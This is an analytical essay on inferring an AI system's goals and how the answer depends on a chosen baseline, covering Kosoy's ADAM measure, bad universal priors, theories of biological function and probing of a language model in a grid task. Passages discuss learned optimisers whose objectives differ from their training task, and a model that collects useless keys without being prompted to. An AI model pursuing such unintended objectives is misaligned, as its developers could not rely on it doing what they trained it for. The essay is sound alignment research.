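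The twenty-step robot no longer has a clear goal. Suppose "always move" and "always rest" are programs of 3 bits each. A robot that always moves also moves in the first half, so g for "move in the first half" is at most 3 bits and its score is at most −3. The same is true of "rest in the second half". The robot's own policy takes about 12 bits, so "do both" scores at most about 0, while the trivial function scores −1. The earlier disagreement about the robot's goal disappears because no candidate gives a shorter explanation of its behaviour than a plain description does.

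### How far apart can two baselines be?

There are many universal computers, and each has its own simplicity baseline. We can work out how much the choice between two baselines matters if they never differ by more than a fixed factor. Suppose there are positive constants c and c′, neither greater than 1, such that every policy π satisfies

ξ′(π) ≥ c·ξ(π) and ξ(π) ≥ c′·ξ′(π)

Let S(U) again be the set of policies that do at least as well by U as the system does. This set doesn't depend on the baseline. Adding up the first inequality over all its members gives ξ′(S(U)) ≥ c·ξ(S(U)), and the second gives ξ(S(U)) ≥ c′·ξ′(S(U)). If we take logarithms and write g′ for the agency measure under ξ′, we get

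g − log₂(1/c′) ≤ g′ ≤ g + log₂(1/c)

If goal A outscores goal B under ξ, switching to ξ′ can lower g for A by at most log₂(1/c′) and raise g for B by at most log₂(1/c). The description lengths stay the same, so A remains ahead if its lead was more than log₂(1/c) + log₂(1/c′) bits.

Simplicity baselines always satisfy the two conditions. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if we first give it a translator. If the translator for the second computer is a bits long, coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−a), and the second computer then behaves exactly like the first, so we can set c to 2^(−a). With a translator of b bits in the other direction, we can set c′ to 2^(−b). A lead of more than a + b bits therefore remains a lead after the change of baseline.

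Changing the computer that measures K(U) can reduce A's lead by up to another a + b bits. If the translators are 40 and 60 bits long, a lead of more than 200 bits can't be reversed. A smaller lead may be, but the goal that ranks first on one computer will still score within 200 bits of the top goal on the other. So if two people using different computers each list every goal within 200 bits of their own highest score, both will list that goal.

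### Why the uniform baseline is different

No fixed c′ gives such a bound between the simplicity baseline and the uniform one for runs of every length. The uniform baseline gives each sequence of n binary choices a probability of 2^(−n). The program for "always move" is equally short however long the run is, so the simplicity baseline gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−3) at every length. "Always move" is therefore at least 2^17 times as probable under the simplicity baseline as under the uniform one over 20 steps, and 2^97 times over 100 steps.

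Even for a fixed number of steps, the bound may be too loose to help. If one baseline robot moves 50 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, then over twenty steps log₂(1/c) is 46.4 bits and log₂(1/c′) is 17.0 bits. "Do both" led by only 4 bits under the uniform baseline, which was too little for the bound to guarantee that it would stay ahead, and it lost its lead under the other baseline.

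The difference in g is bounded in one direction, though. A short program can make the computer copy all further coin tosses into the system's actions, which reproduces the uniform baseline. If that program is r bits long, the simplicity baseline behaves like the uniform one with probability at least 2^(−r), so its g can exceed the uniform g by at most r bits. The same reasoning applies to any other baseline that a program can sample from.

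This gives the simplicity baseline a stronger claim to special status than the uniform one. If a system has a g of 1,000 bits under the simplicity baseline, it has at least 900 under every baseline that a 100-bit program can sample from. A high g therefore stays high under these baselines, but the order of goals can still change. For the robot, "rest in the second half" has a g of at most 3 bits under the simplicity baseline and 33.2 bits under a baseline in which robots mostly move.

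### ADAM

Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, also searches for the beliefs that best explain a system's behaviour. It considers every computable utility function U together with every universal computer M. The Solomonoff prior built on M supplies the beliefs for calculating expected utility. The measure is

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

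where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π by U, given the beliefs that M supplies. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to specify the goal and the computer together. Strictly, ADAM is the least upper bound of these scores, since there may be no single best pair.

The first term is large if only long programs can match the system. The second prevents us from making the first large by choosing a contrived goal or doctored beliefs. Kosoy's earlier measure, goal-directed intelligence, penalized unusual beliefs according to how far they were from one Solomonoff prior, while ADAM applies a penalty for specifying the computer that produces them.

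Kosoy lists four properties of ADAM. The first is that AIXI has an infinite score because no program can match it. AIXI is an idealised agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that maximises expected reward using the Solomonoff prior.

Second, a computable policy can score at most about K(π), for the same reason that g is capped. Kosoy suggests reading ADAM as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

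Computable policies can also score as high as we like, with nearly all their bits contributing to the score. To construct one, we fix a goal and beliefs and set a standard of performance that no program shorter than n bits can meet. The shortest program that meets it has at least n bits, and no shorter policy performs as well. Its score is reduced only by the fixed number of bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs.

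Finally, changing the reference computer that measures K changes ADAM by no more than a constant. The beliefs don't depend on the reference computer, because the search covers the priors of all universal computers. This result comes closest to removing baseline dependence, but it only limits how much the score changes. A different goal could still score highest after the change.

Kosoy also gives two variants. The first replaces the length of the shortest policy with g, computed under a simplicity baseline, so it is the goal score with an added search over beliefs. The second is the logarithm of an average of 2^g over all pairs of goals and beliefs, with simpler pairs weighted more heavily. It therefore measures the total weight of the candidates, while the first measures only the best one.

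Up to a constant, ADAM and the averaging variant are each at least as high as the goal-score variant. The shortest successful policy has a probability of about 2 to the power of minus its length, and other successful policies can only add to that probability, which lowers g. The average includes the best pair. It is an open problem whether all three are equal up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM because she doesn't know whether the variants fully share its third property.

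Another open question is whether random policies can score high on ADAM. A policy made from random bits has a long description and therefore a high cap on its score. Kosoy conjectures that such policies nevertheless score low on average, no higher than about the length of the program that generates them. If she is wrong, a high score wouldn't distinguish a planner from a randomly generated policy.

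### When one policy fits two goals

To infer a utility function, Kosoy first simplifies the problem by fixing the beliefs and searching only over goals. The candidates are the functions with the highest or nearly highest scores. Switching the computer that measures description complexity changes these scores by a bounded amount, but this bound doesn't apply to changes in the beliefs.

The bound from the two translators shows why she expects a stable answer for highly agentic policies but not for a rock. The trivial function always scores close to zero, so if a policy's best score is also near zero, no goal can have a safe lead over the trivial function. A high score gives the best goal a large lead over the trivial function, but a stable answer also requires a large lead over the runner-up.

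The second-simplest goal that fits a policy can be almost as simple as the simplest. A perfect chess program that always opens by advancing its king's pawn might have the goal of winning, or the goal of winning with the added condition that any game it opens by advancing its queen's pawn is worthless. Its policy is optimal for both goals, since it never opens with the queen's pawn. The second goal takes a few more bits to describe, but changing computers can easily erase a difference that small.

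Kosoy had already allowed for small differences of this kind in her uniqueness conjecture. She conjectured that if a policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, those functions are "locally equivalent". This means that for any course of events, if we consider only those that share a long enough beginning with it, we can turn one function into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. The multiplier and the constant may differ for different beginnings.

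A reader in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether one could change a utility function far from anything the optimal policy would do. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", and the agenda now includes a note saying so. Her counterexample works like the chess program. Pick an action the policy never chooses, and set the utility of everything after it to zero, the lowest possible value. The policy is still optimal, because the change only lowers the value of an option it already rejected. But the new function is constant across the courses of events that follow that action, while the old one varies, so no positive multiplier can turn one into the other.

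Ruling out changes to actions never taken wouldn't be enough to save the conjecture. Suppose a system gets points for an unbroken run of successes, and one action always gives it the best chance of continuing the run. If the run has length n, its utility could be 1 − 2^(−n) or 1 − 3^(−n). Always choosing that action is best under both functions. But the first function approaches 1 more slowly than the second as the run gets longer, so multiplying by one constant and adding another can't turn one function into the other. This policy is very simple, though, so the conjecture might still hold for highly agentic policies.

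The same reader asked about stretching a utility function in a way that preserves its order, such as squaring it. Kosoy answered that this generally changes what a policy should do, because it changes expected values. Someone who is indifferent between a certain 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1 would prefer the gamble after squaring, because the certain option falls to 0.25 while the gamble's expected value stays at 0.5. So we can learn more about a utility function from behaviour under uncertainty than just the order of its outcomes. The counterexamples show that we can't learn everything about it this way, even if we know the whole policy and assume it is optimal.

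### How much damage can a constant do?

A bounded change is reassuring only if the bound is small compared with the differences that matter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied how a bad choice of universal computer affects AIXI. The choice does limited harm if the Solomonoff prior is used only for prediction. For a sequence that a program could generate, the number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's description complexity, and changing computers changes that complexity by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its actions determine what it gets to observe.

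One example is the dogmatic prior. It is built from any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and an environment that sends the agent to "hell", where it never gets reward again, if it ever departs from π. As long as the agent follows π, the environment behaves just as AIXI would otherwise have expected, so the agent never sees evidence against the threat.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior makes this environment 100 times as probable as the ordinary mixture of environments. While the agent follows π, it remains about 99 per cent sure that the threat is real. Departing from π has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so the agent keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

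Programs for the ordinary computer need only about 7 extra bits to run on the computer that produces this prior, so behaviour can change completely even when the constant in one direction is tiny. In the other direction, Leike and Hutter's upper bound on the translator's length includes K(π), because the translator must describe the policy that the threat enforces.

They also constructed an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions at each step. The computer reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so the agent should expect the same observations and rewards whatever it does, which makes every policy optimal.

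These priors undermine the measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed, which averages a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". They proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior gives it almost the highest possible score. AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score if the measure uses a different prior from its own.

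Leike and Hutter also found that comparing policies without weighting environments does too little to distinguish them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any rival that acts differently, some environment gives the policy more reward than the rival.

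ADAM has some protection against the dogmatic prior. We could explain the policy "do nothing" by supposing that a system believes any other action leads to hell, but we would have to count the complexity of the computer that supplies this belief. Describing that computer includes describing the policy, so for a complicated policy the added complexity cancels the benefit, just as it does for the contrived function.

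The reference computer is harder to deal with, since a goal's score doesn't include any bits for the choice of computer. Suppose a strange goal takes 300 bits to describe on an ordinary computer. We can build another computer that outputs this goal whenever a program begins with 0, and runs the rest of the program as usual if it begins with 1. The strange goal now takes 1 bit, and every other goal takes 1 bit more than before. The strange goal's score has improved by 300 bits relative to the others, although the new computer is just as universal as the old one.

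An obvious response is to allow only natural computers. Markus Müller tried to define them without choosing a starting point, as Leike and Hutter describe. He considered how likely universal computers are to simulate one another, given the lengths of their translators, and looked for a stable distribution over computers. No such distribution exists. We could instead require short translators to and from a reference computer, which would exclude the computer that favours the strange goal, but Leike and Hutter point out that we would then have to choose the reference computer. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reached the same conclusion.

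People's interests could enter through the choice of language. A chess player's language has short words for openings that a biologist would need several sentences to explain, so a goal involving those openings looks simpler to the chess player. But the biologist can adopt the chess player's words by first defining them, which adds a fixed number of bits. A few pages of definitions won't change the result if the best goal leads by a million bits, but they could easily change the order of two goals that differ only in how they treat one opening.

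AIXI itself has a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside other agents, still treats bad universal priors as a problem but says that more exploration can alleviate it. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that occasionally defies the threat of hell can discover that the threat is false. A baseline can't be corrected this way, because it isn't a belief that observations could prove wrong. Watching the robot for longer tells us more about its policy, but not about which computer we should use to measure the alternatives.

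### The low scores of short planners

A different objection is that ADAM gives low scores to programs that are obviously agents. Exhaustive search is easy to describe, even though it may take an extremely long time to run. A program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, and its code would need little more than the rules and a search procedure.

A strong commercial chess program can have millions of lines of code. The exhaustive program does at least as well at winning, so the first term in ADAM's formula can't exceed the exhaustive program's length. Subtracting the description of the goal removes most of the rules of chess, leaving roughly the length of the search procedure. The strong program can therefore get only a modest score with "win" as its goal, regardless of its design.

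A reader made a more general argument in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A planner can approximate the best policy for a goal Û, with a number n that controls how good the approximation is. Its description takes about C + K(Û) + K(n) bits, where C is the length of the planning algorithm. Even an enormous n adds few bits if we define it with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that small inputs produce numbers far too long to write out. If n is the function's value for an input k, K(n) is only about log₂ k.

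ADAM can interpret this planner as pursuing a different goal, Ū. If Ū is nearly as long as Û or longer, the cap limits the score to about 2C + log₂ k bits. If Ū is much shorter, we can compare the planner with a copy of the same algorithm that pursues Ū directly. The reader assumed that this copy would achieve Ū at least as well as the planner does, so the score would be at most about C + log₂ k bits. With a planning algorithm of 1,000 bits and k equal to 1,000, the planner can't score much above 2,000 bits, even though no physical computer could match its performance.

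The argument isn't a proof, because the assumption about the second copy may fail for some goals. But it fits how ADAM's highest scores arise. With unlimited computing time, any result that a short program could eventually calculate adds very little to a policy's score. Policies with very high scores must contain information that short programs can't compute, such as details of AIXI's choices. That is a strange requirement for an agent, and no chess program or animal seems to meet it.

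Kosoy replied that she was aware of the problem and considered the version with unlimited computation only a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts the resources needed to run a program. In an earlier proposal, she added the logarithm of the computing time to the length of the description, so that searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the total as writing down n bits of the answer.

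Suppose a planner takes 200 bits to describe and searches 2^1,000 plans, while its goal takes 50 bits to describe and is quick to evaluate. If we measure complexity as description length plus one bit for each doubling of running time, the planner's complexity is 1,200 bits. Its score can now be as high as 1,150, provided that no simpler policy does as well. The contrived function doesn't benefit, because it has to run the planner to determine which behaviour to reward, so its complexity is also about 1,200 bits.

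The proviso matters because a planner that only ever faces one situation can be replaced by a policy that simply stores the winning plan. If the plan takes 300 bits to write down, the policy also takes about 300 bits, and the planner scores at most 250. A system that has to plan in many different situations is much harder to replace with a list of answers. This seems right, since one success is weaker evidence of agency than success in a wide range of circumstances.

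If we count computation, however, we also have to decide how many bits to add for each doubling of time, and perhaps of memory. With a small penalty, exhaustive search adds few bits and the planner's score stays low, but a large penalty may make the score much higher. Orseau and colleagues faced a similar choice when they considered penalising devices for slow computation. The translators between computers don't settle the size of the penalty, because they relate different ways of writing programs, not different penalties for running them.

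Kosoy hopes to base the realistic measure on a "frugal" universal prior, which would favour hypotheses that are short and take little computation. Finding such a prior is one of the research directions in her agenda. In 2025, she announced papers on ambiguous online learning and on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, neither of which is about inferring goals. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request that raised no money, Kosoy sought to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and described the theory as one the group was still building.

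### Why prefer simplicity?

Even a perfected simplicity baseline would need a justification. For beliefs about the world, the justification is the limit on prediction mistakes, which holds because observation corrects a predictor's initial assumptions. We can't justify ξ this way, because it makes no predictions about the system.

The one-way bound provides a different reason to use the simplicity baseline when asking whether a system pursues a given goal unusually well, since a high g under that baseline implies a high g under every baseline that is easy to describe. But the residents of a particular town are not easy to describe, so the bound implies little about g under the priest's baseline. It also doesn't determine how to rank two goals, and the priest would still want to know how Sutton differs from his neighbours, not from a random computer program.

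A defender of the fixable-flaw reading could answer that the priest is asking a narrower question, and that "what is Sutton's goal?" means "which goal does a simplicity baseline favor?" The ascribed goal would then be independent of the priest's purposes, at least where one goal has a large enough lead. But this is a proposal about what the question means, and the stability bound can't prove it. The bound shows that people who accept a simplicity baseline will largely agree about clear cases, not that everyone has reason to accept one.

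## Can facts about the system itself fix the baseline?

A simplicity baseline is the same for every system. We could instead take the baseline from the system itself, using the variants it once competed with or the other things it could have done. The priest and the detective would then have to use the same baseline for Sutton, because facts about him would determine it.

### What selection favoured

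Biologists use history to separate what something is for from what it merely does, such as the heart's pumping from its thumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out an analysis of this difference that the philosopher Larry Wright offered in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Philosophers call such theories etiological because they define a thing's function by how it came to be there.

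Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Suppose a man grips a pole and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but conducting electricity isn't its function. Wright accepted the counterexample, and most later versions of the formula require a process of selection. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) roughly restates the definition Millikan published in 1984. On this definition, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function and it exists partly because they did. A diseased heart that can't pump therefore still has the function of pumping.

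A history of this kind could settle the dispute about the twenty-step robot. Suppose an engineer started with robots that moved 90 per cent of the time, randomly changed their programs, and kept the ones that used the least power late in the run. The robot's rivals were then real robots that mostly moved. If we use them as the baseline, "rest in the second half" is the best-scoring goal, whatever anyone now wants from the robot.

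But some etiological theories don't require a trait to have had competing alternatives. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong theory from a weak one. On the strong theory, a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over alternatives in the same environment. The environment has to be the same for the comparison to be fair. Buller's example is that lifting a chair doesn't prove you are stronger than someone who can't lift a chair bolted to the floor. On the weak theory, which Buller prefers, a trait has a function if it is hereditary and helped the organism's ancestors to survive and reproduce. A trait that has never varied can therefore have a function, even though there is no alternative to compare it with.

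Buller also argues that even the strong theory needs more than a comparison of variants. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy. If warmth and weight always go together, bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats are equally successful, since they are the same bears. To show that the coat is for warmth, we have to know how the coat helped the bears. The goal score has the same limitation. If the same variants do at least as well by two goals, both goals have the same g under the historical baseline, and only their description lengths can distinguish them.

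Even people who agree on a system's complete evolutionary history may disagree about what its signals represent. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often food. Selection favoured the frog's visual system because it responded to such things and because the frog got fed by snapping at them. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value. Millikan holds that it represents food, because the parts of the frog that use the signal did their job only when food was there.

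### A robot trained twice

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them to improve its performance. Developers often then fine-tune the network, training it further on a narrower task. The network at the start of training and the network just before fine-tuning are two natural baselines.

Suppose the office robot runs on a network that its developers first trained to deliver parcels and then fine-tuned to stay off the east stairs. Robots with random weights mostly spin on the spot. Only about one in 2²⁰ (about a million) delivers parcels as well as this robot, but nearly all avoid the stairs because they never reach them. Among robots with the delivery training but no fine-tuning, half deliver at least as well, and one in 4,096 avoids the stairs as reliably. The numbers are invented, but the description lengths match those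 in the earlier example.

| Candidate goal | K(U) | Random weights: g | Random weights: score | Before fine-tuning: g | Before fine-tuning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 5 | 20 | **15** | 1 | −4 |
| Avoid the east stairs | 9 | 0 | −9 | 12 | **3** |
| Do both | 14 | 23 | 9 | 13 | −1 |

Both baselines come from the robot's own past, but they imply different goals. The first shows what all of its training achieved, and the second shows what fine-tuning added.

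One way to choose between the baselines is to count only recent selection. Some philosophers of biology define functions this way, because selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but flight is no longer a function of penguins' flippers. This seems to favour the later baseline. But selection can also preserve a trait by removing harmful changes. If the developers kept penalising failed deliveries during fine-tuning, recent selection maintained delivery too. An etiological theorist could then say that the robot's behaviour has both functions, without asking which scores higher.

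We can get a similar answer from the goal score by mixing the two baselines. If each supplies half of the random policies, "deliver" scores about −3, "avoid the stairs" −8 and "do both" about 0. "Do both" ranks first as long as each baseline supplies at least 0.5 per cent of the policies. Delivery is easy for one population and avoiding the stairs is easy for the other, so only the combination is hard for both. People who disagree about how much weight each stage of training deserves can therefore still agree about the goal. But the lead is fragile, because with equal weights "do both" beats the trivial function, which scores −1, by only one bit. Someone who insists on a single stage will still get a different answer.

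Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument about populations. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defends a theory on which a trait can gain a function by lasting longer than its rivals, even if nothing reproduces. If an infant learns that a piercing cry gets its father's attention better than a quieter one, the piercing cry gains the function of getting attention. A standard objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet resisting erosion isn't the function of their hardness. Garson responds by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Critics have called the appeal to populations arbitrary, and he replies that it follows from the theory's commitment to realism, the view that functions don't depend on anyone's goals or research agenda.

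Neither baseline in the table would pass Garson's test, because robots trained separately don't affect one another's chances. (They would if the developers trained many robots and kept only the best.) The nearest thing to a population is inside the network, where training that makes one action more probable in a given situation makes the alternatives less probable. We could therefore compare the robot's behaviour with the actions it tried during training, weighted by how often it tried each one. But those frequencies changed, because the robot acted almost at random on the first day and rarely failed a delivery by the end of the first stage. We would again have to choose a moment in training or take an average.

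Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's theory can already give functions to the products of selection within a lifetime. These are derived functions, which a product gets from the device that made it. The mechanism that colours an octopus's skin has the function of camouflage, so a new pattern it produces has that function too, even if no octopus has shown the pattern before. By the same reasoning, a trained robot could get its function from its developers' purposes. A robot that had learned only to spin on the spot would then still have the function of delivering parcels. That function is what the robot is supposed to do, but it is a poor guide to what the robot is trying to do.

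### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends wouldn't notice the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. According to an etiological theory, his heart has no function, and if the content of thoughts depends on functions, his brain states aren't about anything. A historical baseline would also leave him without goals, even while he asked for coffee and drank it.

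Some philosophers reply that we should distrust our intuitions about such cases. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that produced a replica of his old car, except that the replica's fuel gauge didn't respond to the amount of fuel. Dretske thinks it would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, as we might, because it was never designed to show how much fuel there was. He argues that we could be wrong about Swampman in the same way.

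Millikan gives a different reply to her own version of the case. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, just as "water is H₂O" is a theory of what water is, and not as a description of how people use the word "function". People can understand a word and still misapply it, as when they mistake fool's gold for gold. In her view, a thing's present abilities are a reliable sign that it has functions, because nothing nearly as complex as a person has ever existed without the right kind of history, but those abilities aren't what gives it functions.

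These replies work better for functions than for goals. Someone who meets Swampman may want to predict whether he will drink the coffee or throw it. Once they know his dispositions, knowing his history can't improve the prediction.

The same difficulty can arise without cosmic accidents. Suppose another company trains a robot first to avoid the east stairs and then to deliver parcels, and ends up with the same policy. Under the baseline from just before fine-tuning, the original robot's goal is to avoid the stairs, while the new one's is probably to deliver parcels, even though the two robots would do the same thing in every situation. This result is acceptable in a theory of functions, since two identical objects can be meant for different jobs, but it is much harder to accept if we ascribe goals in order to predict behaviour.

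### What the system could have done

Another baseline includes only the policies that the system could carry out with its body, information and computing power. This excludes some bad comparisons. If the office robot has wheels and can't use stairs, every available policy avoids the east stairs, so g for avoiding them is 0. A robot without a camera may deliver only half its parcels correctly and still do better than it would under nearly every other policy available to it. Some tests of language models make a similar adjustment by measuring a model's abilities before checking whether it uses them to pursue a goal.

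Which policies count as available depends on what we hold fixed. If we keep the robot's body and change its program, it could follow a huge number of policies. If we also keep its program and that program is deterministic, the only available policy is the one it has, and g is 0 for every goal. If we let the body change, climbing stairs is available again. With a language model, we could vary the weights, or keep the weights and vary the prompt (the text the model responds to).

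People's purposes may matter here. Developers deciding whether to retrain a model have reason to compare it with the same network under other weights, while a user who can only rewrite the prompt has reason to compare it with the same weights under other prompts. The developers and the user may agree about everything the model can do in each sense of "can". This supports the interest-relative reading better than the priest and the detective did, because the comparisons come from the system's own abilities. But it still doesn't show that only one of the comparisons reveals the model's goal.

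Agreement about which policies are available wouldn't settle their probabilities either. If a computer stores each of a network's weights as a 16-bit number, the hardware fixes a finite list of possible settings, but we can still assign probabilities to them in different ways. We could treat every stored value as equally likely, or treat equal distances on the number line as equally likely. These methods give different results because the most common 16-bit format for decimal numbers has as many values between 1/1,024 and 1/512 as between 1 and 2. For a weight between −2 and 2, the probability of falling between 1 and 2 is about 3 per cent by the first method and 25 per cent by the second.

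Perhaps we could use only the alternatives that the system itself considers to set the baseline, as Davoody Beni's criterion for agency suggests. For example, a chess program that lists the legal moves and evaluates each one has already produced a set of alternatives.

Using the policies a system considers as the baseline works badly for the goals it pursues most reliably. Suppose an honest cashier never considers stealing from the till. All the policies she considers are honest, so g for "be honest" is 0, while a cashier who is tempted every day and resists gets a high score. Similarly, a chess program that discards obviously losing moves before evaluating the rest gets no credit for avoiding them.

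### An objective stored inside

If we can look inside a system to see which alternatives it considers, we may also be able to see what it is looking for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. We can read such a system's goal from that objective without comparing the system's policy with others. The definition also distinguishes a trained system's goal from the task its developers trained it on, since training could produce a system with a different objective.

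Suppose the office robot's program generates a hundred routes, calculates how many parcels each would deliver, and follows the route that would deliver the most. Its objective is to deliver parcels. If an engineer changed the calculation to reward visits to the kitchen, the robot would start visiting the kitchen. This would show that the calculated score determines which route the robot follows, and we wouldn't need to know how a robot acting at random would have behaved.

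The definition is harder to apply elsewhere. A short routine that finds the lowest point of a curve also searches for values that do well on an explicit objective, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal in the way a person does. A network that responds to each Go position with a strong move may do no searching, and would then have no goal under this definition. We also don't have a good test for whether a network or a human brain represents something explicitly.

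A stored objective may be open to interpretation. Many chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions by counting pieces and checking the safety of the king. In most positions, the program maximises this score. We could say that it aims for high scores, or that it aims to win and uses the score to estimate its chances. The code shows how the score affects its moves, but we may still have to decide which description to call its goal.

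Kosoy has discussed whether a system's values depend only on its behaviour or also on how it produces that behaviour. Her simpler measure seems purely behavioural, because it depends only on the policy. The version in Definition 1.6 also refers to the program's source code, but she suggests the code mainly serves to locate the agent in the universe.

She then points out that agents in some of her models can run calculations on an attached computer. An agent's policy includes these calculations, which she compares to conscious thoughts, so two systems that move in the same way can have different policies if one plans its movements and the other looks them up. To identify such an agent, we would have to check that the calculations physically took place. This broadens what counts as behaviour, but her measure would still need a baseline over the broader policies.

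### What probes found in a language model

Researchers can't read an objective from a language model's code, because training stores what the model has learned in billions of weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They gave the model a text version of a grid with walls and prompted it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

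They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One probe predicted the contents of each grid cell and was right about 70 per cent of the time, while a simpler linear probe did much worse. The better probe found the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. When limited to a single square, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

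Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the map that the probe had recovered. About 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. This is some evidence that the model was heading for the goal using an imprecise representation of the grid. However, the real grid was the better guide to its behaviour overall, since about 87 per cent of all its moves were optimal there, compared with 82.5 per cent on the recovered map. The researchers suggest that choosing one location for the goal hides the model's uncertainty.

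They also tried to recover the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about the problem, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. This comparison uses a uniform baseline, which may overstate the result. Routes through a grid often continue in one direction and seldom turn straight back, so a decoder that had learned only these patterns would also do better than uniform guessing.

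Finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations at all layers at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every activation for the grid is much like showing the model another grid. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had found the map, didn't change the model's choices.

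Arghal and colleagues also review earlier studies in which language models selected parts of their output before producing the words that led up to them. Such planning could be part of a search, but neither the planning nor the blurred map is an objective in Hubinger's sense. The map represents where the goal square is, but the instruction to go there came from the prompt. A different prompt might have led the model to avoid the square, with no change to its weights. The evidence therefore supports something like a temporary goal, but not a standing goal that the model has in every task.

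Other runs did show a hint of a disposition that the prompt hadn't specified. When the grid included a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

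Which of the model's behaviours stands out depends on the baseline. The model stands out for reaching the goal square when compared with copies of itself that have no instructions, and for collecting keys when compared with agents that all reach the goal and choose evenly between equally short routes. Examining the model's internals could in principle show whether its tendency to collect keys works as an objective or is only a habit, but the map probe had no category for keys.

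The structural approach doesn't need a baseline for a program that we can read, at least if the program searches with a clear objective. For a model like this one, facts about its training and abilities rule out some comparisons and give us reasons for others, but they leave more than one possible. The "no anchor" premise, that nothing about a system determines its baseline, is therefore too strong as a claim about every system, though a weaker version still holds for language models.

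## What follows for inferring an AI system's utility function?

Suppose a developer asks for the utility function of the language model that crossed the grid and sometimes collected useless keys, and a measure returns "reach the square". On the interest-relative reading, this answer leaves out the baseline and the purpose that made it correct. The full version might be "compared with copies that have no instructions, and for someone who wants to know whether the prompt works, the model is trying to reach the square". The report could still be wrong, perhaps because someone miscalculated a probability. But a report with a different baseline could give collecting keys as the goal and be just as correct.

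If dependence on a baseline is a fixable flaw, an inferred utility function is an estimate of a fact about the system, like a thermometer reading. If one measure identifies the square as the goal and another identifies keys, at least one of them is flawed, and better measures should bring the estimates closer together.

Someone who only wants to predict the model's next move can test either reading against what the model does. The choice between them matters more when someone acts on the inferred utility function.

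### Pursuing someone else's goals

Kosoy wants an AI system to act on the goals it infers. In what she calls superimitation, one agent (the imitator) receives the policy of another (the original), infers the original's goals and pursues them much better than the original does. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour, a field called inverse reinforcement learning, has the more modest aim of producing a system that performs as well as the person it learned from, or better only because it makes fewer random errors.

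In Kosoy's proposal for safe AI, the original is a human user. The AI system would search its model of the universe for agents, then pick the one in the tightest loop of cause and effect with its early outputs, such as the person reading its screen. It would imitate the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's mind. Its advantage over the user could come from faster hardware or from calculations the user can't do.

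Kosoy points out a difficulty with this plan. The imitator can presumably infer the goal exactly only in the limit where the original's g is unbounded, but an original like that already acts optimally and needs no help. Real people have a finite g, so errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the imitator gains by planning better.

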